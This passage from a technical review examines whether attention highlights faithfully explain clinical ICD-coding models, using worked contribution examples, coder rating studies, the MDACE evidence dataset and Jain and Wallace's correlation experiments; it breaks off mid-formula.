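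Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *CAR-MIL* for networks that classify microscope slides from many small image patches. They interpret the projection as the logit the network would produce from one patch alone. For HLAN, the projection is the logit, apart from the bias, that would result if one sentence's hidden state had all the weight.

Suppose a note has three sentences and the bias is zero:

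| Sentence | Weight | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The logit is 1.10 and the probability about 0.75, so the model assigns the code. A display of the weights would give sentence A the deepest colour, although B contributes three times as much. Sentence C counts against the code, as "chest x-ray clear" might for pneumonia, but the display would show it in a paler shade of the same colour.

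Dong and colleagues print HLAN's weights but not its projections, so a reader cannot calculate the contributions in their example note. For heart failure, the past medical history had a weight of 0.8. Another sentence could have contributed more only if its projection were over four times as large, so the history probably contributed the most. For atrial fibrillation, the same version of HLAN gave 0.49 to the discharge diagnosis and 0.41 to the history. The history would have contributed more than the diagnosis if its projection were about a fifth larger. Anyone with the trained model could calculate the contributions with one dot product per sentence.

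### Equal projections and small changes in weight

If all three projections are 1.1, the logit is 1.1 whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.75, and so do weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

In this case the contributions are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.11, in exact proportion to the original weights. The weights are a perfect explanation according to the contribution formula, yet the prediction doesn't depend on them. This can happen in a hierarchical model because the second Bi-GRU passes information between sentences and can make their hidden states similar. If an experiment shuffles a model's weights and the prediction stays the same, the reason may therefore be that the hidden states all supported it equally.

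One can also ask what would happen if the model gave a sentence slightly more attention. Chraki and colleagues derive the answer for the score that goes into the softmax. In HLAN's notation, the logit changes at the rate

βᵢ (rᵢ − m), where m = Σⱼ βⱼ rⱼ

so more attention raises the logit only if the sentence's projection is above the weighted average m. In the table, m is 1.10 and the rates are −0.36 for A, 0.57 for B and −0.21 for C. More attention to A would *lower* the probability of the code, even though A's contribution is positive, because A would take some of its extra weight from B. When all the projections are equal, every rate is zero.

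This second measure also avoids a weakness of the contributions. A model whose projections are all lower by 1.0 and whose bias is higher by 1.0 makes the same prediction for every note, but A now contributes −0.30 instead of 0.30. Whether a sentence counts "for" or "against" a code therefore depends partly on how much of the logit comes from the bias. The rates are the same in both models because they depend only on differences between projections.

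### When large weights go with large contributions

Attention weights rank the contributions correctly if the projections are positive and similar in size, or if larger weights go with larger projections. They also identify the largest contributor if one sentence has nearly all the weight and its projection is not close to zero. The equations alone don't guarantee any of these conditions.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, a large language model. They split each token's contribution to the output of an attention layer into three factors: its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the output, and how closely the vector's direction matches the output's. Weights alone would be enough to explain the contributions if all the vectors had about the same length and direction, but they explained only 5.5% of the variation. Much of the shortfall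 came from the first token of the text, which often receives a great deal of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the weights explained 44.9%, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%.

They also removed tokens from four language models in order of importance. At every removal rate, ranking tokens by contribution identified the important ones better than ranking them by weight. The percentages don't carry over to HLAN, because these models are transformers and the contributions are to a layer's output, not to a diagnosis code. A GRU also keeps every entry of a hidden state between −1 and 1, which limits how much hidden states can differ in length. They can still point in different directions, and direction mattered more than length in Llama.

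Weights and contributions can also agree closely. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) describes a network for synthetic face images that applies attention to three steps of an image-generation process. The network's average weights and average shares of the contribution were nearly the same. But agreement is much easier to reach with three items and averages over a whole test set than with a hundred sentences in a single note.

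There is also a theoretical reason to expect some agreement. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) start from the same weighted sum, applied to the words of a text with two possible labels. They call a word's projection its polarity score and the number that goes into the softmax its attention score, and they work out how training changes both.

Training adjusts the numbers in a network in small steps that reduce its error. Sun and Lu found that one part of each step raises a word's attention score if the word pushes towards the correct label more strongly than the text as a whole does. Words that occur mostly under one label should therefore end up with large polarity and attention scores, while words that are equally common under both labels should end up with small ones.

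The analysis assumes that:

- Word vectors go straight into the attention layer, with no recurrent network in between.
- The two labels are equally common and mirror each other, and every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral.
- Training is close to a point where the error stops falling.
- The scaling factor, by which the model divides the attention scores before the softmax, is neither very small nor very large.

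Their experiments on film reviews and newsgroup posts mostly agreed with the theory when the scaling factor was 10. With a factor of 100 on a set of short film reviews, positive words received *lower* attention scores than neutral ones, but accuracy hardly changed (81.2%, compared with 82.2% for a factor of 10). The weights had become almost equal, and the polarity scores were enough to make the predictions, so a network can be nearly as accurate when its attention weights are uninformative.

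*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, only a few tokens carry the signal. After two training steps, the vector that scores the tokens points towards that signal, and it aligns more closely when there is more data. The theorem holds in the limit where the vectors have very many dimensions.

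These results make it less surprising that HLAN put so much weight on "chf" and "fib", because a word strongly associated with a code is a good candidate for a high attention score. However, words that count strongly against a label also get high scores under Sun and Lu's argument. ICD codes are also far from balanced, since most are absent from nearly every note. HLAN applies attention to hidden states, which breaks the first assumption.

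### What a hidden state carries

The contribution βᵢ rᵢ belongs to a position in the note. Attributing it to the sentence at that position requires assuming that the hidden state mainly represents that sentence, but both of HLAN's Bi-GRUs mix in neighbouring text.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured this mixing in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* and found only a weak relationship between input words and the hidden states at the same positions, on three text classification tasks. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they used gradients to measure how much each word influenced each hidden state, in LSTM and transformer models. They also tried sparse attention, which gives most positions a weight of exactly zero, and found that the sparse weights agreed less well with other measures of importance than ordinary weights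 did.

Sun and Lu also tried a scaling factor of 0.001, which multiplies the differences between attention scores by a thousand and so puts nearly all the weight on one position. Without a recurrent network, accuracy on film reviews averaging 183 words fell to 55.5%, barely better than guessing. With an LSTM before the attention layer, it was 87.7%. This is indirect evidence that the LSTM had gathered information from much of the review into the one hidden state that received the weight.

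Sun and Lu do not draw this conclusion, and part of the difference may come from having an extra layer rather than from mixing information between words. Replacing the LSTM with an ordinary layer that handles each word separately gave 73.3%, so an extra layer seems to help even without mixing, but this is still 14 points below the LSTM. If one highlighted word can represent most of a film review, a weight of 1.0 on "atrial" is weak evidence that HLAN used only that word.

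Mixing can also affect the weights, which the contribution formula takes as given. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe "combinatorial shortcuts" in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* In their extreme example, a network puts its weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then predict the label from the position of the weight, regardless of what the words mean.

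To demonstrate the effect, Bai and colleagues trained a network on film reviews but let it put weight only on the first five words and on four added tokens, A, B, C and D, which were the same in every review. The part of the network that set the weights had access to the full review. If attention picked out meaningful words, the added tokens should have received very little weight. With a simple sum after the attention layer, they received 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews, nearly all of it on A, and 93.5% in negative reviews, nearly all of it on B, C and D. Bai and colleagues trace the pattern to the word vectors, which they had kept fixed. The vector for "A" happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three were slightly closer to "bad".

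By the contribution formula, A would be an important contributor to many positive predictions. That is correct for the last step, but the prediction ultimately depends on the words that led the network to select A.

Bai and colleagues designed this experiment to provoke the problem, since the first five words of a review are often useless. The figures come from the training data. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the added tokens' share was only 17.0% in positive reviews but still 85.2% in negative ones. They think the later layers learn to use the weights as a clue because the weights those layers receive always depend on the text already. To test this, they first trained those layers with random weights. The added tokens' share then fell to 6.9% and 20.6% in the version with the simple sum, which is good support for their explanation.

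HLAN's design makes this shortcut harder but not impossible. It scores words against a fixed vector for each code, while the network in the experiment computed a new vector from each review. But a word's score also depends on its hidden state, which depends on the rest of the sentence, so a neutral word could receive a large weight because of a more informative word nearby. HLAN's odd highlight on "local" for neutropenia might be an example, though Dong and colleagues did not test this.

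### Word weights and their products

At the word level, the softmax also has to give weight to some word even when the sentence is irrelevant. Sun and Lu found a small example in the text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, so none was important by the model's own measure. The softmax still gave "progress" the largest weight because its score was the least negative. Attention scores before the softmax would reveal this, but highlights don't show them.

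HLAN partly solves the problem by multiplying word weights by sentence weights for display. In the version that divides notes into chunks, "fib" had a word weight of 1.0 for atrial fibrillation and its chunk had a weight of 0.18, so the product is 0.18. Words in an irrelevant sentence with a weight near zero would be barely visible.

If HLAN had no second Bi-GRU, these products would have a clear meaning. Each gᵢ would equal the sentence vector xᵢ, and the logit would be

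z = Σᵢ Σₜ βᵢ αᵢₜ (w · hᵢₜ) + b

The product βᵢ αᵢₜ would then be the correct weight for the hidden state at word t of sentence i, but calculating that state's contribution would also require the projection.

The second Bi-GRU breaks this formula, because a word can affect the hidden states of every sentence in the note. Take a simplified case with two sentences, in which the second layer leaves the first sentence vector unchanged and adds 0.8 of it to the second:

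g₁ = x₁ and g₂ = x₂ + 0.8 x₁

With sentence weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the document vector is

d = 0.1 x₁ + 0.9 (x₂ + 0.8 x₁) = 0.82 x₁ + 0.9 x₂

If one word has all the weight in the first sentence, the product of its word and sentence weights is 0.1, but its hidden state enters the document vector with a factor of 0.82. The display would show this word as faint and another as bright even though the two count almost equally. In a real GRU, the gates depend on the text and information travels in both directions, so no fixed factor could replace 0.82, and a better way of multiplying the weights would not fix the display.

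### Removing weight and removing text

A natural way to test a highlighted sentence is to set its weight to zero and see how the prediction changes. For sentence B in the first example, this lowers the logit from 1.10 to 0.20 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.55. Also rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 gives a logit of 0.29 and a probability of 0.57. In both cases, the hidden states of A and C don't change, so they still contain any information they took from B.

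Deleting the text of B, unlike setting its weight to zero, makes the model compute new hidden states for the remaining sentences and new weights from those states. In the two-sentence case above, setting the first weight to zero still leaves 0.72 of x₁ in the document vector, while deleting the first sentence removes x₁ entirely. Setting a weight to zero tests the hidden state at one position, so only deletion corresponds to a coder's question of whether the model would still have assigned the code if the sentence had not been in the note.

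Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exactly how attention weights relate to two other kinds of explanation in a transformer with a single attention layer and no recurrence. Its hidden states do not mix words, so each weight applies to one word and its position in the text. If the weights are only loosely related to the other explanations in this model, they are unlikely to be more closely related in a recurrent one.

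Lopardo and colleagues first looked at the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. In this model, the gradient is the attention weight multiplied by the sum of two terms, one for the effect of changing what the word contributes and one for the effect of changing how much attention it gets. Words with larger weights therefore tend to have larger gradients. Lopardo and colleagues accept that some correlation should exist, but warn that it may not hold in deeper models. The two terms also depend on the output layer and can be negative, so a word with a large weight may lower the score.

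They then examined LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words from a text many times, replaces them with a placeholder, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts in which no word occurs twice, and with limits on how large the scores and vectors can be, LIME's value for a word is approximately

1.5 × (αₜ rₜ − αₜ′ rₜ′)

Here rₜ is the word's projection onto the output layer, and the symbols with a prime are the weight and projection of the placeholder at the same position. (With several sets of attention weights, one averages over the sets.) LIME compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's. A word appears unimportant when the two are equal, however large its weight, and the weight has no effect when the word's projection is zero.

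In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods they tried did. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than the weights, because they take the output layer into account and some of these methods show the sign of a word's contribution. This is a strong objection to using the weights alone. It is a weaker objection to deriving explanations from attention, since in their model multiplying each weight by its projection recovers the main term in LIME's formula. In HLAN, that correction works only for the hidden states in the last layer. Replacing a single word in HLAN's input changes the hidden states around it, the word weights, the sentence vector and potentially every sentence weight in the note.

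## Judgements by physicians and comparison with human-marked evidence

The equations show how highlights can misrepresent the basis of a prediction, but not how often the highlighted words are medically correct. For HA-GRU and HLAN, the published evidence on this is mostly a few notes that the models' authors printed. Mullenbach and colleagues had already gone further in 2018 by asking a physician to rate text that CAML selected. Later, professional coders marked the evidence in several hundred patient records so that a program could score any model's highlights against the coders' markings.

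### One physician and 100 codes

CAML has label-wise attention but no recurrent network or hierarchy. It slides filters along the note, so each hidden state depends on only ten consecutive words. Its last step is the same kind of weighted sum as in HLAN, so an attention weight can still be a poor measure of how much a passage contributed. But the weight can't reflect information from a word fifty words away, as it can in a recurrent model.

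For the test, Mullenbach and colleagues took a random sample of 100 predicted codes from the MIMIC-III test set. They used four methods to find the most important four-word phrase for each code, and added five words of context on either side:

- For CAML, they took the phrase with the largest attention weight.
- For a plain convolutional network, they took the phrase whose filter responses counted most towards the code.
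- For logistic regression on word counts, they took the phrase whose words had the largest total of coefficients, the numbers that this model adds up to score a code.
- For text matching, they took the phrase closest in wording to the code's official description, with rare words counting for more.

The physician saw the code, its description and the four snippets, but not which method had produced each snippet. He selected every snippet that he felt adequately explained the code, and could mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

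| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Text matching | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues don't specify whether the first column includes the second, so CAML's snippets were adequate for between 46 and 68 of the 100 codes. They concluded that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment", which is too strong, because the physician rejected the snippets for at least about a third of the codes.

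The second row is the more important result. Text matching compares the note with the title of the code and uses no predictive model, so it would return the same snippet however the code had been assigned. Its snippets therefore can't explain how CAML reached its predictions. The physician still liked them about as much as CAML's, which means the test measures only plausibility.

The comparison somewhat favored text matching, because Mullenbach and colleagues excluded note-code pairs in which no phrase shared a word with the code's description, about 12% of the pairs in the test set. Counting these pairs as failures would lower text matching's scores to roughly 42 and 18, still close to CAML's. With 100 codes and one physician, chance alone could easily move any of these counts by ten, so a difference of a few points means little.

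Logistic regression supports the same point, because it came third of the four methods even though it is arguably the most faithful to its own model. Its coefficients are exactly what the model adds up, though a single phrase is only part of that sum.

The methods make different errors in the printed examples. For "foreign body in main bronchus", CAML picked text about a bronchoscopy that revealed a large mucus plug, which the physician rated highly informative. Text matching picked a sentence about medication "to help your body maintain your blood pressure", presumably because of the word "body". For systolic heart failure, CAML picked a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not select, while logistic regression picked "systolic dysfunction", which he rated highly informative.

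### Six coders and 3,813 codes

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Their model, RAC, is a transformer with label-wise attention that starts from the wording of each code's title. They extracted one set of snippets using the attention weights and another using distillation, in which a simple linear model for each code learns to imitate RAC's output and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

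They collected 3,813 predicted codes on which the two versions agreed and showed both snippets for each, in shuffled order. Six certified professional coders rated them part-time over three weeks. Two annotators without coding experience did the same full-time over two weeks. These are the shares that each group rated informative or highly informative:

| Snippets from | Professional coders | Lay annotators |
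|---|---|---|
| Attention | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Distillation | 9.4% | 57.3% |

The coders clearly preferred attention, and the 62% figure is more reliable than any from the 2018 test because it is based on so many codes. But they also found 38% of the attention snippets irrelevant. Kim and colleagues did not report results separately for correct and incorrect codes, so some of those snippets may have been irrelevant because the note contained no evidence for the code.

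Plausibility also depends heavily on the reader. The lay annotators accepted six times as many of the distilled snippets as the coders. Even for attention, the two groups agreed on only 39% of the snippets that at least one of them called highly informative. Kim and colleagues sensibly conclude that highlighted text does not enable an untrained person to do a coder's job.

One of their sample questions shows a problem with rating snippets. The code is for dental caries, and the attention snippet ends with "multiple dental extractions", but those words are in the five-word margin of context. The four words with the highest average weight were "and right heart catheterization". The distilled snippet has the same problem, with its weight on "s p exploratory laparotomy" and the dental extractions again in the margin. A coder who reads the whole snippet could reasonably call either one informative,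 although in both cases the method picked a procedure on another part of the body. Mullenbach and colleagues also used five-word margins, so their counts may include some snippets rated informative only because of the surrounding words.

### MDACE: evidence marked in advance

Researchers have to collect new ratings for each model, but they can reuse marked passages. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, published the first public dataset of such passages for clinical coding. *Code Like Humans* (2025) still counted it among very few public resources that link codes to individual words in long notes.

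Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders, who worked on MIMIC-III records for two months. The teams followed different rules:

| | Inpatient team | Professional-fee team |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Instruction | Mark enough to justify each code | Mark all the evidence for each code |

The first instruction matches how coders work, since they normally stop looking once they have found support for a code. It also means that a model can highlight a valid mention of hypertension and get no credit because the coder marked a different one. Most spans are very short, averaging about two tokens. The coders used ICD-10, and Cheng and colleagues converted the codes to ICD-9 so that others could use the evidence with older models.

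Before the main work, both members of each team annotated the same three records independently. Their agreement was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After they had discussed their differences and a supervisor had settled the rest, it was 0.97 and 0.96. These later figures, which people often quote, mainly show that the discussions succeeded. The earlier ones are a better guide to how far two competent people differ when they work independently. Much of the initial disagreement came from marking the same or similar words in different places, or from optional codes that only one of them had assigned.

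The new coders also confirmed only 45% of the hospital's original codes for the inpatient records. Cheng and colleagues suggest missing operation notes and changed coding rules as reasons. Only codes that the new coders verified have marked evidence.

To score a model, Cheng and colleagues treat every token with a weight above a threshold as highlighted and compare the result with the marked tokens. They compute precision, recall and F1 as they do for codes, but over tokens. A stricter version requires whole spans to match, and a more lenient one ignores position, so "hypertension" counts wherever it occurs.

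On 61 discharge summaries, CAML's attention reached a token F1 of 21.4% against human-marked evidence. EffectiveCAN, a later convolutional model with label-wise attention, reached 36.2%. EffectiveCAN's precision rose from 40% to 67% when matching words counted regardless of their position, so many of its apparent mistakes were words that had been marked as evidence elsewhere in the text.

CAML's figure is an average of three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12 points. One run matched the coders' marks far better than the other two. The 2018 physician probably rated snippets from only one trained copy of the model, and snippets from another copy might have received a noticeably different score.

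Cheng and colleagues also trained EffectiveCAN's attention directly on the marked evidence, by adding a penalty for weights that differed from the coders' marks. This raised the token F1 to 43.0% but left the accuracy of the codes on the validation data practically unchanged, at 58.1% compared with 58.3% without the marked evidence. Training can evidently make attention weights more plausible without making the model any better at coding. Whether the model also comes to rely on the marked words is a separate question, which comparing several kinds of explanation can help to answer.

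### Attention against gradients

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They trained a transformer with label-wise attention ten times and scored several explanation methods on the same 61 summaries. One method used attention, and another multiplied each token's input vector by its gradient. They noticed that these two often failed on different tokens, so they also tested the product of the two scores, which they called AttInGrad. A token needs a high score from both methods to rank highly.

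They added two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the average proportional fall in a code's probability when they mask the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same fall when they mask low-scoring tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | Token F1 | No highlight at all | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4% | 64.7% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
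| Attention | 36.6% | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6% | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Attention does far better than chance on every measure here, and it agrees with coders more than the gradient method does. It is also good at picking tokens whose removal hurts the prediction. But it leaves out some tokens that matter, since masking tokens with low attention weights lowered the probability by more than masking tokens with low gradient scores. For this model, attention highlights seem informative but incomplete. AttInGrad improves on attention in every column, which would be hard to explain if the attention weights already contained all the information in the gradients.

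Other gradient methods scored about the same as the one in the table. Edin and colleagues could test LIME on only one trained copy because it took around 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics card, which is also too slow for any coding department to use. On that copy, LIME reached 36.1% and attention reached 38.3%.

Token F1 varied much more between training runs for attention (standard deviation 5.3 points) than for the gradient method (1.2 points). Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to tokens without any letters or digits, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. These tokens made up 32% of the summaries but only 6% of the marked evidence, and attention often gave them large weights. Highlights scored worse on both plausibility and comprehensiveness in runs with more of these tokens among the top five.

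They suggest that the transformer stores information about surrounding words at these otherwise empty positions, and the attention layer collects it there. Nothing in training determines which positions the network uses for this, so they can differ from run to run. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what is known about hidden states in recurrent networks. A highlighted comma may accurately show where the last layer found its information, even though it looks absurd to a coder. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%, but this changes only what the coder sees and leaves the model as it was.

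Edin and colleagues also trained their own model's attention on marked evidence, as Cheng and colleagues had done, and its F1 rose from 36.6% to 42.2%. If the model had learned to use the words that coders use, gradient explanations should have improved as well, but their F1 rose only from 31.6% to 32.0%. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that this training mostly corrects the attention weights and does little to the model's underlying logic, which seems the best interpretation of the results. Sufficiency worsened for attention, rising from 0.29 to 0.42, but it also worsened for the gradient method, so part of that change may come from the model itself.

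Explanations were nearly as plausible without training on marked evidence. AttInGrad reached 41.9% when applied to a copy of the model trained to predict codes with about 90% of the tokens masked. Setting the threshold for a highlight still required some marked evidence.

### At least one correct word in 80% of cases

F1 scores are a poor guide to whether a hospital's coders would find the highlights useful. Beckh and colleagues took two models trained by Edin and colleagues, one with marked evidence and one without, and sorted their highlights into categories. A match is exact if the highlighted tokens are the marked ones. It is proximate if every marked passage has at least one highlighted token and any stray highlights lie within ten tokens of a marked passage. Anything else with some overlap is a partial match.

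The better model, which had trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of 586 test cases. Two authors then reviewed the cases with no overlap and judged that about half of the highlights meant the same as the marked text. That would bring the share close to 90%, though the two had only basic medical knowledge and did not consider the context. This is a good result for a coder who needs a pointer to the right part of a long note.

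Beckh and colleagues, however, used AttInGrad rather than attention weights alone, and they chose the copies with the best explanations out of fifty. The 80% is therefore closer to an upper limit for current methods than to what a coder would get from the attention weights of an ordinary model.

The result also includes codes the model did not assign, because the scoring covers every code with marked evidence. The better model predicted the code in only 374 of the 586 cases. Since 80% of 586 is about 469, the method must have highlighted a correct word in at least 90 or so cases where the model had not assigned the code. HA-GRU did the same with cellulitis. Where the highlights missed the marked evidence entirely, the model still gave the code an average probability of 0.47, not so far below the 0.61 for exact matches.

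Finding the right words and assigning the code are related but different tasks. Edin and colleagues found that attention agreed better with the coders on codes that the model assigned correctly (39.6%) than on codes that it missed (27.7%).

Beckh and colleagues noticed some highlights that a coder might reject. A model highlighted "acyclovir", a drug that treats shingles, along with "shingles", and "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs for high blood pressure, along with "hypertension". For depressive disorder, it highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". The researchers point out that a drug doesn't establish a diagnosis, because doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions.

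If the model did rely on "acyclovir", the highlight faithfully shows a questionable shortcut that a coder or engineer would want to know about. MDACE scoring would count the highlight as an error because no coder marked the drug, and a method that showed only "shingles" would score higher. Scoring by agreement with human evidence can therefore penalise a method for accurately showing a model's flawed reasoning. Edin and colleagues make the general point that when a model relies on irrelevant features, its explanations can look plausible only if they don't reflect how it reached its prediction.

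A bigger gap is that MDACE can't be used to evaluate the highlights for codes that a model assigns wrongly. It contains no evidence for codes that its coders didn't assign, so there is nothing to compare these highlights with, and the cases are excluded from the score. This matters because a coder depends on the highlights most when the suggested code is wrong. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many such cases there are.

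### Coders at work with suggested codes

Hospitals want to know whether highlights make coders faster or more accurate, and whether coders trust them to the right degree. Ratings and overlap scores are only proxies for these outcomes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of the outcomes themselves. Several other groups have timed people at work, but with systems that differ from attention highlights in important ways.

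*MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a system for Chinese medical records that shows supporting evidence with each code it suggests. Junior and intermediate coders coded 100 records alone, with an existing coding model, and with MKE-Coder. The intermediate coders were about 3.3% more accurate with MKE-Coder than in either of the other scenarios. They also worked 37% faster than they did alone and 33% faster than with the other model. They reported that evidence made them trust the system more. But MKE-Coder also suggests different codes from the other model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the evidence.

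Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, ran a randomised trial of a tool that suggests five to seven codes for a note. Fifteen participants coded 20 notes each, half with the tool and half without. The tool cut the median coding time by 123 seconds, or 46%, on longer notes, but the difference on shorter notes was not significant. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on longer notes and from 60% to 70% on shorter ones, but with so few participants both gains could be due to chance. Even the longer notes averaged only 307 words, about a fifth of a typical MIMIC-III summary. Chomutare and colleagues also describe a Taiwanese study in which a tool improved coders' F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 but saved hardly any time.

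In a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified specialists, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* found that a language model reduced coding time without loss of accuracy. Satisfaction varied with the coders' experience and generation. These trials are good evidence that suggested codes can save time, but they don't isolate the effect of highlighted text.

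*Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system, based on a hierarchical attention network, that a medical centre in Kaohsiung put into routine use in February 2023. In development, the network did better than BERT, a transformer, and reached an F1 of 0.66 over all codes and 0.82 on the 50 most frequent. Lu and colleagues compared the network's codes with those of professional coders for 2,632 discharges. In 24% to 32% of the discharges each month, the network's codes did not include the primary diagnosis. They conclude that the system reduces working time, but they analysed diagnostic categories and payment weights, not time. They set out to measure agreement on codes and did not test whether highlighted text helps.

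None of these studies tested the highlights of a hierarchical recurrent model with people at work. The larger rating studies and the MDACE comparisons didn't include such a model either. CAML and EffectiveCAN are convolutional, and the models of Kim, Edin and Beckh are transformers. For HLAN, the closest evidence is still one clinician's review of a selection of its false positives. A proper test would give coders the same suggested codes, some of them deliberately wrong, with attention highlights, text-matching highlights or no highlights. The most useful measure would be how many of the wrong codes the coders accepted in each condition.

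### What a coder can and cannot check

The practical argument for settling for plausibility is that a coder answers for the code, not for the model. If the highlighted text is "bronchoscopy performed showing large mucus plug", the coder can read it, compare it with the coding rules and decide, whatever the model relied on. By this standard, attention is a reasonable tool, and a hospital should choose whichever method coders agree with most. That might be attention trained on marked evidence, AttInGrad or, for some codes, plain text matching. Beckh and colleagues found that for codes such as snoring, the marked evidence is nearly identical to the code's description, although for most codes the two share almost no words.

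The argument works only when the highlighted text is enough to settle the code, and often it isn't. A note may mention pneumonia on admission and report three pages later that a scan ruled it out. A highlight on the first mention looks convincing, and the coder would have to read the rest of the note to find the scan result, which is the work that highlights are supposed to save. In *MKE-Coder*, the top rating for evidence means that coders can trust the code without reviewing the whole record, which saves time but could let an error through.

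Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations could persuade coders to accept wrong codes, and Beckh and colleagues mention over-trust as a risk, but neither group measured it. HLAN's mistaken lung code for the patient with pancreatic cancer suggests that the worry is reasonable. The model highlighted only "metastatic", so a coder who looks for the word "lung" and doesn't find it has good reason to reject the code. If it had instead highlighted a stray remark about a shadow on the chest x-ray, the evidence would have looked more convincing, and the coder would have been more likely to accept the mistake.

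## Comparing and changing the weights of a trained model

Coders can judge whether highlighted text supports a code, but only experiments on the model can show whether it relied on the highlighted text. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute over attention with their experiments in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and giving a trained model very different weights should change its prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, tweets and question answering, and on two coding tasks with discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

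### Diabetes and anaemia

In the first coding task, a model decides whether a summary has the ICD-9 code for diabetes. In the second, every patient has anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, and the model decides whether it is acute or chronic.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,858 | 2,188 |
| Training summaries | 7,734 | 5,098 |
| Test summaries | 1,614 | 1,262 |
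| F1 of the Bi-LSTM | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Both tasks are much easier than choosing among almost nine thousand codes, since the model makes only one prediction for each note. In the diabetes task, about one in five test summaries has the code.

The main model is a Bi-LSTM that reads the whole summary as one sequence, followed by a single attention layer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained a model with no recurrent network, which they call the "average" encoder. It passes each word's vector through one ordinary layer, so each hidden state depends only on its own word. Despite its name, this model still learns attention weights.

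### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. For the first, they held the attention weights fixed while calculating the gradients, because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention that a heat map shows for it. For the second, they deleted one word, ran the whole model again and measured how far the prediction moved. Their measure of this movement was the total variation distance:

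TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here p and q are the predicted probabilities before and after the deletion, and k runs over the possible answers. With two possible answers, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. If deleting a word lowers the probability of diabetes from 0.75 to 0.55, the distance is 0.20.

Each method ranks all the words in a summary, and Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. One takes every possible pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word ahead. If they do, the pair is concordant, and if they put different words ahead, it is discordant. For n words, *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the formula as

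τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that both rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

These are the average correlations with the attention weights, grouped by what the model predicted:

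| Prediction | Gradient, Bi-LSTM | Leave-one-out, Bi-LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not diabetic | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetic | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The correlation was statistically significant for every summary, but with about two thousand words in a note, even a weak relationship is easy to distinguish from chance. Still, the two coding tasks had among the highest correlations for the Bi-LSTM. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, tau with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

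Jain and Wallace blame the mixing of words in the recurrent network's hidden states. The algebra supports them. With the weights held fixed, the gradient importance of word t is proportional to

| Σⱼ αⱼ (w · ∂hⱼ/∂xₜ) |

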